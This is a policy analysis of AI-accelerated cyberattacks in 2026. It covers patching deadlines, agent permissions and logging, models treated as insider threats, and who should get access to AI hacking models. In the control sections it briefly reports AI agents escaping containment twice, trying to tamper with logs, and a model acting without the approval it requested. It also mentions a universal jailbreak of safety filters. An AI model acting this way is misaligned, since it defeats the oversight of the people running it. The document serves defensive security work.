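For many outcomes, the draft's only guidance is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". That fits the NCSC's finding that attackers are using old weaknesses. But NIST wrote the draft a year ago, before Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face incident, so companies that give agents wide access need more detailed guidance than it offers.

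### Shorter patching deadlines

CISA's June directive on patching binds only civilian federal agencies but is starting to affect companies too. CISA's acting director "strongly encourages all partners" to adopt similar rules, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory for its providers by 7 December. Experts quoted in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* thought the directive would inevitably influence the rest of the private sector.

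CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases its deadlines on four questions about exposure, known exploitation, automation, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. The security company Tenable counts 16 combinations of answers, which lead to five deadlines. The table shows some of them.

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Attackers use the flaw, and it gives total control | Three days, plus a check for intruders |
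| Attackers use it on an exposed system, can automate the attack and gain partial control | Three days |
| The same, but attackers cannot automate it | Two weeks |
| Lowest-risk flaws | Next scheduled upgrade |

An agency that cannot patch in time must disconnect the system. Cybersecurity Dive points out that some manufacturers need more than three days to write a patch, so an agency could lose the use of a critical system while it waits.

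Even three days may be too slow to prevent the first attacks. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites an estimate by the security firm Checkmarx that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days. CISA's shortest deadlines also apply only to flaws that attackers are already using. They can limit how far an attack spreads, but some organisations will have been hit before the countdown begins, so the directive also asks agencies to look for intruders.

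On 27 October, for example, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two days left to address the flaws. The deadline fell eight days after PHP released its patch.

### Fewer exposed systems and safer logins

A company can reduce its exposure before anyone finds a flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the NCSC's advice of 1 December as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. If a file server is reachable only from inside the office network, an attacker with a working exploit first has to get in some other way, which gives the company more time to patch and another chance to notice the intrusion.

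The first task is to find out which systems are exposed to the internet. Companies often have test sites they've forgotten about, old remote-access tools and equipment that a supplier connected years ago. CISA requires agencies to identify and tag every publicly exposed system, and to confirm their list of internet addresses and domain names each quarter. A company can do the same, then switch off what nobody needs and put the rest behind a login.

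The login becomes the next target. Megas and colleagues warn that AI makes phishing messages and fake websites more realistic and helps attackers tailor them to one person. Staff training is less useful when the fakes look real, but security keys still work. If a company can't afford keys for everybody, it makes sense to start with administrators and people who log in remotely.

Heaton reports that about 31% of the data breaches in Verizon's 2026 study began with an exploited flaw. Flaws overtook stolen logins, previously the most common way into companies, for the first time in the study's 19 years. Stolen logins are now second, and patching alone would not stop them.

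### An identity for each agent

An agent often runs under the account of the employee who started it. It can open everything the employee can, and the company's records cannot show whether the employee or the agent deleted a file. Giving the agent its own account solves both problems.

The company should then give that account only the permissions the task requires. For example, an agent that sorts incoming reports of software flaws needs to read the reports and the company's list of systems, and to write draft recommendations. It does not need to install software, change the firewall or read payroll files. If an attacker hides an instruction in one of the reports and the agent follows it, the damage is limited to what the account can do. Credentials that expire when the task ends limit the damage further.

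NIST's draft mentions continuous authentication with digital credentials as one way to secure defensive agents. The agency is also writing more detailed controls for single agents and for groups of agents that work together.

### Models as possible insider threats

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the broadest case for such limits in a post on 10 October, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He argues that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or parameters, the way a programmer can usually trace a program's behaviour to particular lines of code. Companies nevertheless let models see their most sensitive data and take important actions, and those companies remain responsible for the results whatever assurances a developer gives.

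Companies already manage powerful employees they cannot fully predict by verifying who they are, limiting what they can reach and recording what they do. Nadella wants companies to treat models the same way, because any capable actor can make mistakes or be compromised, even without bad intentions. He would "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" by putting the controls outside the model, in ordinary software that it cannot change.

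In *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, Constantin (2026) counts seven rules in the post. A company should not depend on a single model or let a model verify its own work. It should record every meaningful action, test the whole system continuously, decide for itself what each model may do, and have its results checked independently. It should assume from the start that a model is compromised, and an authorised person should be able to stop the model mid-task. When something goes wrong, the company should tell the people affected and share the lessons.

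In tests, Astra sometimes requested permission to act and then acted without getting an answer. Separate software that blocked the action until someone approved it would have prevented this.

Outside controls can fail too, as OpenAI's did in July. The comparison with employees understates the problem of scale, since one employee cannot become 700 attackers overnight. A company therefore also needs to limit how many agents run and how much computing power they use.

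Nadella has a commercial interest in the argument because Microsoft sells software for managing accounts and security, though this does not make him wrong. Nine days after his post, the company introduced controls for what it called the "agentic insider" (Riley, 2026, *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*). A customer who followed his rules on independence would hesitate to buy the model, its controls and its monitoring from one supplier.

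### Logs and the power to stop an agent

A log should let someone reconstruct what an agent did without relying on the agent's own account. For each action, the log should record the time, the agent's identity, the tool used, the system reached and the person who approved the task. The company should store the log where the agent has no write permission, because OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the July incident.

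In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but may also apply to companies that use such agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Under the guidance, organisations should then preserve evidence, shut down the activity, and verify and strengthen the containment before they restart. OpenAI's agents escaped a second time a day after testing resumed, which shows why containment should be verified and strengthened first.

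Stopping an agent means closing its window, cancelling its credentials and checking for anything still running, including programs it may have started on other machines. Someone at the company also needs clear authority to do this without first proving that the agent is dangerous. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had a warning but let the test continue.

US banks now have to consider these questions because their examiners may ask about them. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, gave examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI and agents. The framework covers the permitted purpose of each system, cybersecurity, outside suppliers, records and internal audit, and gives an example of how to sort agents by risk. It also distinguishes human-in-the-loop control, in which a person approves an action before it happens, from human-on-the-loop control, in which a person supervises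 and can intervene. A bank might require approval for every large payment but only supervision for sorting customer emails. Supervision works only if the person can intervene in time, and an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reads an alert.

### What a company takes on with a less restricted model

A company that joins Daybreak Access or Anthropic's verification programme has to do some of the checking that filters do for everyone else. The developers require secure accounts, but they mostly rely on the company to decide who uses the model and what they use it on.

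The company first has to list who may use the model and remove people from the list when they change jobs. A small list is easier to supervise, and few people need a model that writes exploits. The company also needs a register of the systems these users may test, with the owner's written permission, its start and end dates, and anything that is off limits. For example, if a hospital owns a scanner but rents the software that stores the images, permission to test the scanner does not cover the software supplier's servers.

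The company should record who requested and approved each test, which system it touched and what happened to the results. It also needs to protect the results, because a working exploit or a list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to a thief. Staff have to know that the developer may store their requests and have people review them. If an agent moves from the agreed system to someone else's, the company has a control incident, even if no employee told it to go there. The US agencies' guidance calls for coordinating with the affected parties and notifying the government.

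### A hospital with 40 flaws and two security staff

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regional hospital with two security staff learns of 40 AI-found flaws in one week. The two staff work a total of 80 hours a week, but spending four hours on each flaw would take 160. Another 40 flaws might arrive the following week, so the staff have to rank the flaws.

CISA publishes answers to three of its four questions for every flaw in the CVE catalogue, so the staff mostly need to work out whether their own system is exposed. They must judge new flaws themselves if those flaws don't have a catalogue number yet. The staff also add a question about patients. An older CISA guide, which any organisation may use, similarly ranks flaws by how much an attack would affect that organisation.

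| Group | Flaws | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers already use it | 1 | Gateway for logging in from home | Patch within three days and look for intruders |
| Exposed, no known attacks | 3 | Patient website | Patch this week |
| Internal, could harm patients | 4 | Scanner, infusion-pump server | Isolate now; patch when the manufacturer approves |
| Internal, moderate effect | 10 | Office computers | Update automatically within two weeks |
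| Internal, little effect | 15 | Printers, meeting-room screens | Wait for the next scheduled upgrade |
| Software not in use | 7 | A feature the hospital never installed | Record the reason and close |

A week with 40 recorded flaws could plausibly include one that attackers exploit. If they exploit 1.4% of recorded flaws, that weekly total would include an exploited flaw about every other week.

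The gateway is updated before the pump server, even though a pump failure could kill someone, because attackers are already using the gateway flaw and could get through it into the pumps' network. Rushing the pump server's update could also harm patients, since a faulty patch could stop the pumps just as an attack could. The NCSC advice described in Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* recommends updating by default but makes exceptions for safety-critical systems.

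Suppose the scanner has no patch yet. The staff can still do several things:

1. Block its connection to the internet and allow it to exchange data only with the system that stores its images.
2. Turn off the vulnerable feature, if the manufacturer confirms that the scanner works safely without it.
3. Set an alert for any connection that the new rule should have stopped.
4. Agree with the doctors how to treat patients if the scanner has to be switched off.
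5. Ask the manufacturer for a date and set a day to review the decision.

If the gateway had no patch, the staff would restrict it to the few people who need it for emergencies, or shut it down. Doctors would then be unable to read scans from home, so a senior doctor should take part in that decision.

Sorting the 40 flaws takes 10 hours, at 15 minutes each. The gateway takes 12 hours, the three exposed systems 18, the four medical systems 20, and checking the automatic updates 10. That makes 70 hours, which leaves 10 for the two people's other work. An AI agent could reduce the sorting time by matching reports to the hospital's list of systems. The staff should still check some of its answers, especially the seven flaws it would close as "not in use", because a mistake there would leave a flaw unfixed and unmonitored.

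### Whether the measures work

Some evidence suggests that ranking flaws reduces the workload. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* cites an analysis of one large federal agency that found only 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days and 60% could wait. The analysis does not show that the agency suffers fewer break-ins. The new deadlines start on 7 December, so nobody can measure their effect yet.

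Ordinary patching seems to be getting slower. In Verizon's figures, organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. The figures predate the directive, and a growing number of flaws may explain part of the decline. Still, the figures suggest that a shorter deadline will achieve little unless organisations also have enough people to meet it or fewer flaws to fix urgently.

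The evidence on attacks is mixed. In early November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both can be true if attackers are mainly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster, in which case basic measures should still stop many of these attacks.

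Basic measures may not be enough against the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every attempt, though no security team was watching the network. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends measures that detect and contain malicious activity. July's intrusion supports this advice, because Hugging Face's own detection ended it, although late.

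There is even less evidence on controls for agents. NIST held a workshop in May on handling AI incidents, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists work still to do, including updating the agency's incident response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, companies and users. Separate accounts and minimum permissions have a long record with human staff, so they are a reasonable choice for agents while researchers collect better evidence.

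### What small organisations cannot afford

Continuous monitoring is probably the largest cost. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness, and the hospital has two. It could pay an outside firm to watch its network at night, or let software disconnect suspicious machines automatically, though it would have to exempt those that keep patients alive.

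Cybersecurity Dive expects some US agencies to struggle with the forensic checks as well. It reports that even some large departments have small security teams and incomplete lists of their own systems. NCSC also recommends separate computers for administrators and active searches for hidden attackers in higher-risk environments. A hospital is a high-risk environment, but it may have to choose between these measures and replacing old equipment. Nadella's advice to use several models and audit them independently is also easier for Microsoft to follow than for a company with 30 employees.

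Small organisations can take some of the most useful steps. In May, NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* urged all organisations to get ready for a rush of updates. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, the guidance told them to turn on automatic updates and to patch systems at the edge of the network first, then work inwards. A small firm can also shut down an unused remote-access tool in an afternoon. It cannot patch software that it rents from a cloud company, so its best chance to influence patching is the contract, which can set deadlines for the supplier to fix flaws and report break-ins.

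## Who should have access, who should choose, and how long restrictions hold

A small firm that does little more than install updates relies on better-equipped defenders to find flaws before attackers do. The strategy of differential access gives those defenders earlier or better use of AI hacking tools than attackers can get. Researchers described it in detail in June 2025, ten months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Most sides in the present dispute accept the aim but disagree about who should apply the strategy and how strictly.

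### Three degrees of access

The researchers criticized developers at the time for restricting an ability based on how criminals might misuse it, without systematically checking whether important defenders could use it safely. Attackers could still steal a strong model, build their own or use an open one just behind the frontier. Defenders without anything similar would be unprepared, a danger the researchers called "offensive overhang".

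They proposed three approaches, which shade into one another.

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk abilities | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium- and higher-risk abilities | Vetted users, in tiers | Complicated to run, and may favour rich organisations |
| Deny by Default | Abilities that would let criminals attack like a state, or make ordinary defences useless | A few selected defenders | Shuts out small firms and independent researchers |

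The choice depends partly on the model. The researchers suggested rating its hacking skill in several fields, from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state), and using the highest score, so a model that rates 2 in one field and 5 in another counts as a 5.

Who should get access also depends on the defender. The researchers asked how much other people rely on an organisation, and how securely and quickly it could use a model. Makers of operating systems and large cloud companies score high on both. Many power and water companies matter just as much but lack skilled staff, so they need practical help along with the model. Security researchers come next, because their work protects others even though few people depend on them directly.

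A user in the middle tier might get a demonstration exploit for a flaw but no detailed plan for attacking a particular target. OpenAI made almost the same distinction in May 2026. Even under Deny by Default, the researchers wanted some defenders to benefit. In one of their schemes, only the operator, possibly a government, has access to the model and uses it to test other organisations' defences. A power company could then learn where it is weak without its staff using the model.

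Under the proposal, the developer of a restricted model may do better to promote access once open models can match it, since attackers will then no longer need anyone's permission. Restrictions should therefore loosen over time, at a pace that depends largely on the developers of open models.

### A small group first

Anthropic took a strict position on access in April 2026, when it had a model that could write working exploits and no filter it trusted. It argues mainly that time is short. In June it wrote that "cheap, fast AI models with powerful cyber capabilities are around the corner". Other companies might release such models without safeguards, in which case "cyberattacks could occur much more often, and in much more unpredictable forms". Martin quotes a similar June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which put the timeline at months rather than years.

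If time is short, it makes sense to spend it on the software most people depend on. A small group can start at once, and the developer can watch it closely. Anthropic also hoped its partners would work out methods others could copy. It planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to reporting and repairing them and getting the patches installed.

Anthropic says it hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". A temporary lead does not produce one by itself, because attackers eventually get a similar model and programmers keep writing new flaws. The lead could have lasting effects if defenders used it to change how they make software. Many of Anthropic's partners already check new code with the model before release. Anthropic also suggests using the model to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent errors like the one in FFmpeg.

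Limiting access to a small group disadvantages everyone outside it. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools, so its argument supports starting with a small group but gives little reason to keep access that limited.

### Wide access for verified defenders

OpenAI describes its aim as "democratizing AI-powered defense". It argues that security depends on many organisations doing different jobs, and calls the result a "security flywheel". A researcher reports a flaw, demonstrates it and advises on a patch. Companies that check software components keep the faulty code out of new products. Monitoring firms look for attempts to exploit the flaw, and network companies block likely attacks while the patch spreads.

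A network company that filters out an attack protects thousands of systems that nobody has patched yet, which gives slower organisations more time to patch. A programme limited to the makers of important software would miss much of this benefit. Glasswing included some network and security firms, but most organisations that could do this work were outside it.

OpenAI expects to admit more people as it improves its verification of users, its limits on what they may do and its monitoring for misuse. This is the weakest part of its view, because an identity check reveals little about intent, and a larger programme has more accounts that could be compromised. One compromised account may be enough for a serious attack. If, for example, each approved account had a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, a programme with 200 accounts would have an average of one compromise every five years,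 while one with 20,000 accounts would have 20 a year.

The two companies' policies have become more similar since the spring. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals as well as organisations, while OpenAI keeps its most permissive models for a small set of approved organisations. They disagree mostly about how much access users should get for passing a given check.

### Selection with the state

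An AI developer knows its model, but a government may know much more about who is under attack. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The attacks affected federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A developer sees only its own customers and what they choose to report. Officials can also consider people who will never be customers, such as the patients of a hospital that cannot afford the model.

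Executive Order 14409 cites critical infrastructure as the reason for involving officials in choosing partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was concerned about "diversion risks" with Mythos 5, and intelligence agencies are better placed than a company to judge whether a foreign service controls an applicant. The June 2025 researchers listed the NSA and CISA among the defenders who should get access first. They thought access to the most dangerous abilities might have to be limited to developers and governments.

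The case for letting government officials choose who gets access weakens when they have other interests. The NSA uses software flaws for spying, and an administration may want to reward friends or punish critics. A government also chooses mainly to benefit its own country. An American official has good reason to put a Texas power company ahead of a Portuguese one, even if the Portuguese company is in greater danger.

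### Rules set by law

Supporters of legislation want criteria that applicants can read and an independent body can enforce. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that under the current system "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". With published rules, a company that was refused access could challenge the decision, and outsiders could check whether a favoured firm had met the conditions.

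This view concerns how someone makes the choice, so it is compatible with a small group or a large one. Anthropic, for instance, favours letting the government block unsafe releases if Congress sets out a fair process.

The usual objection is that legislatures are slow. Congress received the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 and had not passed it by early December. In the meantime, OpenAI released a model with a Critical rating, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published one that on some tests matched Anthropic's restricted model from June. A law that named particular models or fixed a test score would have been out of date before it passed. Rules on who decides, how quickly, and how to appeal would stay current much longer. They could also allow emergency orders, provided that someone reviewed those orders afterwards.

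### Open availability

Open models have uses that no access programme can fully replace. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research among their benefits. A hospital can use an open model to search its own software for flaws without showing them to an AI company. A researcher in a country that OpenAI does not serve can start work without applying for access. No government can switch the model off from abroad, which happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

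The argument for open access is strongest when attackers already have similar tools, because restrictions then mostly affect people who obey them. If a criminal can download a capable model, making a freelance security tester wait two weeks for approval protects nobody.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reconsidered the risks after a run of critical flaw disclosures, including PHP2Shell, that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the cyber risks of AI had "started to materialize", but he thought the most likely explanation of events was that more people and money were going into patching. Reports that incident responders were under strain looked to him "like the system working". That is a fair reading of the disclosures, since maintainers can fix a flaw that a researcher reports, but it is less reassuring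 about the break-ins of the same month.

It makes sense to wait to release a model until similar ones are available, because nobody can undo a release. This is roughly the condition in the 2025 proposal.

The US review framework reportedly exempts open models. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August that these models did not yet match the best American ones. Governments still test open models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint British and American tests of another Moonshot model, including how well it turns known flaws into working attacks.

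### Developers as gatekeepers

Developers now make most of the decisions about access. Axios argued in June that this had created a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with the model could find flaws and build products that a rival without it might not be able to match. Selective access also let the AI companies earn money from their models' most dangerous abilities while they considered selling shares to the public.

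Their best reply is that somebody has to choose. A developer that gave everyone an unfiltered Mythos would avoid favouring any security firm, but would also supply criminals. Both companies have since made their choices less personal. Anthropic replaced much of the lobbying with an application process and published requirements, and OpenAI says it wants objective criteria. A firm that one company turns down can apply to the other, or use an open model that is some months behind. The companies' control over access to any one ability is therefore short-lived, though they gain similar control with each new model.

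These replies leave out a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells Claude Security and OpenAI offers Codex Security, and both products find flaws and suggest repairs, so the companies vet some of the firms they compete with. There is no public evidence that either has refused a rival access because it is a competitor, but a refused firm would have trouble proving it, since neither company has to give its reasons to an independent body. A right of appeal would help even if both companies have been fair. Axios suggested watching whether approved firms pull ahead of the rest, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison yet.

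### How far behind open-weight models are

Each of these views depends on how long defenders have an ability before attackers get it. The time open-weight models take to catch up with restricted ones is a rough upper limit on that head start, because anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without its safeguards.

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag with its own hacking tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced Barry's result in October. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines general ability rather than hacking.

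| Measured by | Period | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | The best at the time | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, on three ranges |
| Raschka (general ability) | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka (general ability) | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

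The five-month figure is the time between Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot's publication of the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro itself in October. The two models performed about equally well on three new AISI ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

The ranges test whether a model can break into a network, so Kimi could do well on them and still be worse than Mythos 5 at other tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in a browser. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. OpenAI's two Astra models had already completed it with their safeguards switched off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The best closed models are still ahead, but abilities that Anthropic restricted in the summer are now partly available to anyone.

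A lag of four to seven months supports limiting access to a small group only if that group works quickly. The case for wide access gets stronger a few months after a model appears, and the case for open availability gets stronger after that. The lag is too long to support the claim that restrictions achieve nothing.

### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. But OpenAI had already released a rival, GPT-5.5, in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI counts both among the largest jumps it has seen on long attack tasks. GPT-5.5 went on general sale with filters, but AISI had found a universal jailbreak for an earlier version of those filters, so a skilled attacker might have had help similar to Mythos's within weeks of Glasswing's launch.

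Kimi K3.1 Pro was available to download about five months after the forecast, just before the predicted period began. Anthropic had warned that rivals might release such models without safeguards against misuse, and an open-weight release has much the same effect. The forecast that many companies would have such models has not come true yet, at least on public tests. OpenAI and Moonshot are the clearest examples of companies that do.

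If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview, Glasswing's first partners had at most seven or eight months before an open model caught up on these network tests. Foreign partners that kept only the older model, and organisations admitted in June, had less time. ENISA received Mythos 5 about two months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, so the long negotiation over access used up most of its head start.

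### Stolen and resold access

Attackers don't have to wait for an open model if they can use someone else's account. Martin reports that the NCSC's warning of 24 November 2026 mentioned cheap open models and "illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models. A reseller can steal accounts or keys, or get them with false details, then send its customers' requests through them. To the developer, the requests seem to come from an ordinary customer.

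Someone who buys resold access to a public model still faces its filters. Access to a trusted account would be worth far more because the developer has already relaxed the safeguards. The NCSC's warning shows that a market for resold access exists, but it is not evidence that approved defenders have lost or sold their accounts. A larger trusted-access programme would create more accounts that could be stolen or sold, which is a reason to keep the group small, or at least to require strict account security in a large one.

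Theft of the parameters would be much worse, because it would end the head start over the thief the same day. A rival can also shorten the head start through distillation, which means training its own model on a closed model's answers. Wider access gives rivals more opportunities to do this, so the number of users may affect how long the head start lasts.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Artex is the framework that has caused the most concern. According to Martin, it was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC named five similar tools. They let a model search exhaustively for weaknesses, learn immediately from failed attempts and attack many targets cheaply.

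The 2025 researchers had anticipated part of this problem. They warned that inexpensive software built around a model can make it much more capable, and cited work in which such software let models complete multi-stage attacks that the models had failed before. Tests that give a model only simple tools may therefore overstate how far behind attackers are.

The clearest numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovery. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to 52 in early October. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 for the whole previous financial year.

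Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator does not count these separately, so the role of AI is uncertain. One attack on a cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers, so the number of attacks may have risen less than the number of reports. The figure of 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, counts some people several times. But the data exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total could be higher.

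On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October. The targets included governments, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure. The attackers' tools made decisions quickly, altered failed requests within moments and immediately tried any login details they found. They also combined several minor configuration errors to gain control of a system. A defender who fixes the most severe flaws first could miss such a combination, because none of the errors looks urgent by itself.

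The rise in AI-assisted attacks began before Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. The NCSC dates the rise to September, and Japan's reports jumped in early October. Attackers therefore did not need a downloadable model at the level of Mythos 5 to cause the increase, and restricting Mythos did not prevent it. This favours giving ordinary defenders better tools, and supports the claim by advocates of openness that restricting the best models does not affect most attackers.

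The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses attackers used were new, which may also be evidence in favor of restrictions. If unfiltered flaw-finding models had been widely available, attackers might have used many more zero-days. Restrictions may have helped to prevent that, or attackers may have had enough old weaknesses to exploit. The reports don't contain enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

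Better tools for defenders may not help immediately either. Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. Attacks that use the frameworks are easy to detect for now, but the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier.

### An illustrative head start

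Whether a head start is long enough depends on what defenders do with it. Let *L* be the number of months before attackers get a similar model, *F* the months defenders need to find the flaws it can reveal, and *R* the months they need to fix them. The time left over is

*L* − *F* − *R*.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose rivals match a restricted model in 9 months. If defenders need 2 months to find the flaws and 4 to fix them, they finish 3 months before rivals catch up. If fixing takes 8 months, the work lasts 10 months, and attackers get a matching model a month before the last repairs are done.

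| Rivals match after | Finding | Fixing | Time left | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2 months | 4 months | 3 months | A small group first |
| 9 months | 2 months | 8 months | None; 1 month short | Wider access for people who can make repairs |
| 5 months | 2 months | 4 months | None; 1 month short | Wider access soon after launch |
| 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | None; 5 months short | Open availability, or general sale with filters |

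In the first case, the small group completes its work in time, so admitting more users would add risk for little benefit. Either the developer or the state could choose the group, and there would be time for an appeal. In the second case, giving the same few companies another search tool would not help. The developer should admit maintainers, suppliers and security firms that can share the repairs, and pay for some of the work. In the third case, the lag is roughly that between Mythos 5 and Kimi. That leaves little time for slow vetting by companies or officials, so any rules would have to be ready before the model is. In the last case, a restriction delays defenders and hardly slows attackers.

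The sum is too pessimistic because it counts only the moment when defenders finish, and a restriction can help even if it ends before then. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate over the first two months and start repairing each one at once. If the lag is 9 months and each repair takes 8, they fix every flaw found in the first month, half of the total, before attackers arrive. If they find the worst flaws first, the head start provides more than half of its possible benefit.

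Which row applies also depends on the software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single release of Firefox, so it resembles the first case. Many open-source projects are closer to the second. Seven months after Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had patched no more than about 12% of the flaws it had reported to them, although some of those reports were recent. A restriction that gives a browser maker with paid engineers enough time can therefore be too short for a library that two volunteers maintain.

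*R* has to include the time until users install the patch, because publishing a repair can help attackers. Firefox's code is public, and a security fix can appear in it before the update reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did so for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who reads the fix does not need a model that can find the flaw, so restricting the best flaw-finding models gives no protection during this period. Mozilla could shorten it by keeping security fixes private until the update is ready, but many smaller open-source projects do all their work in public.
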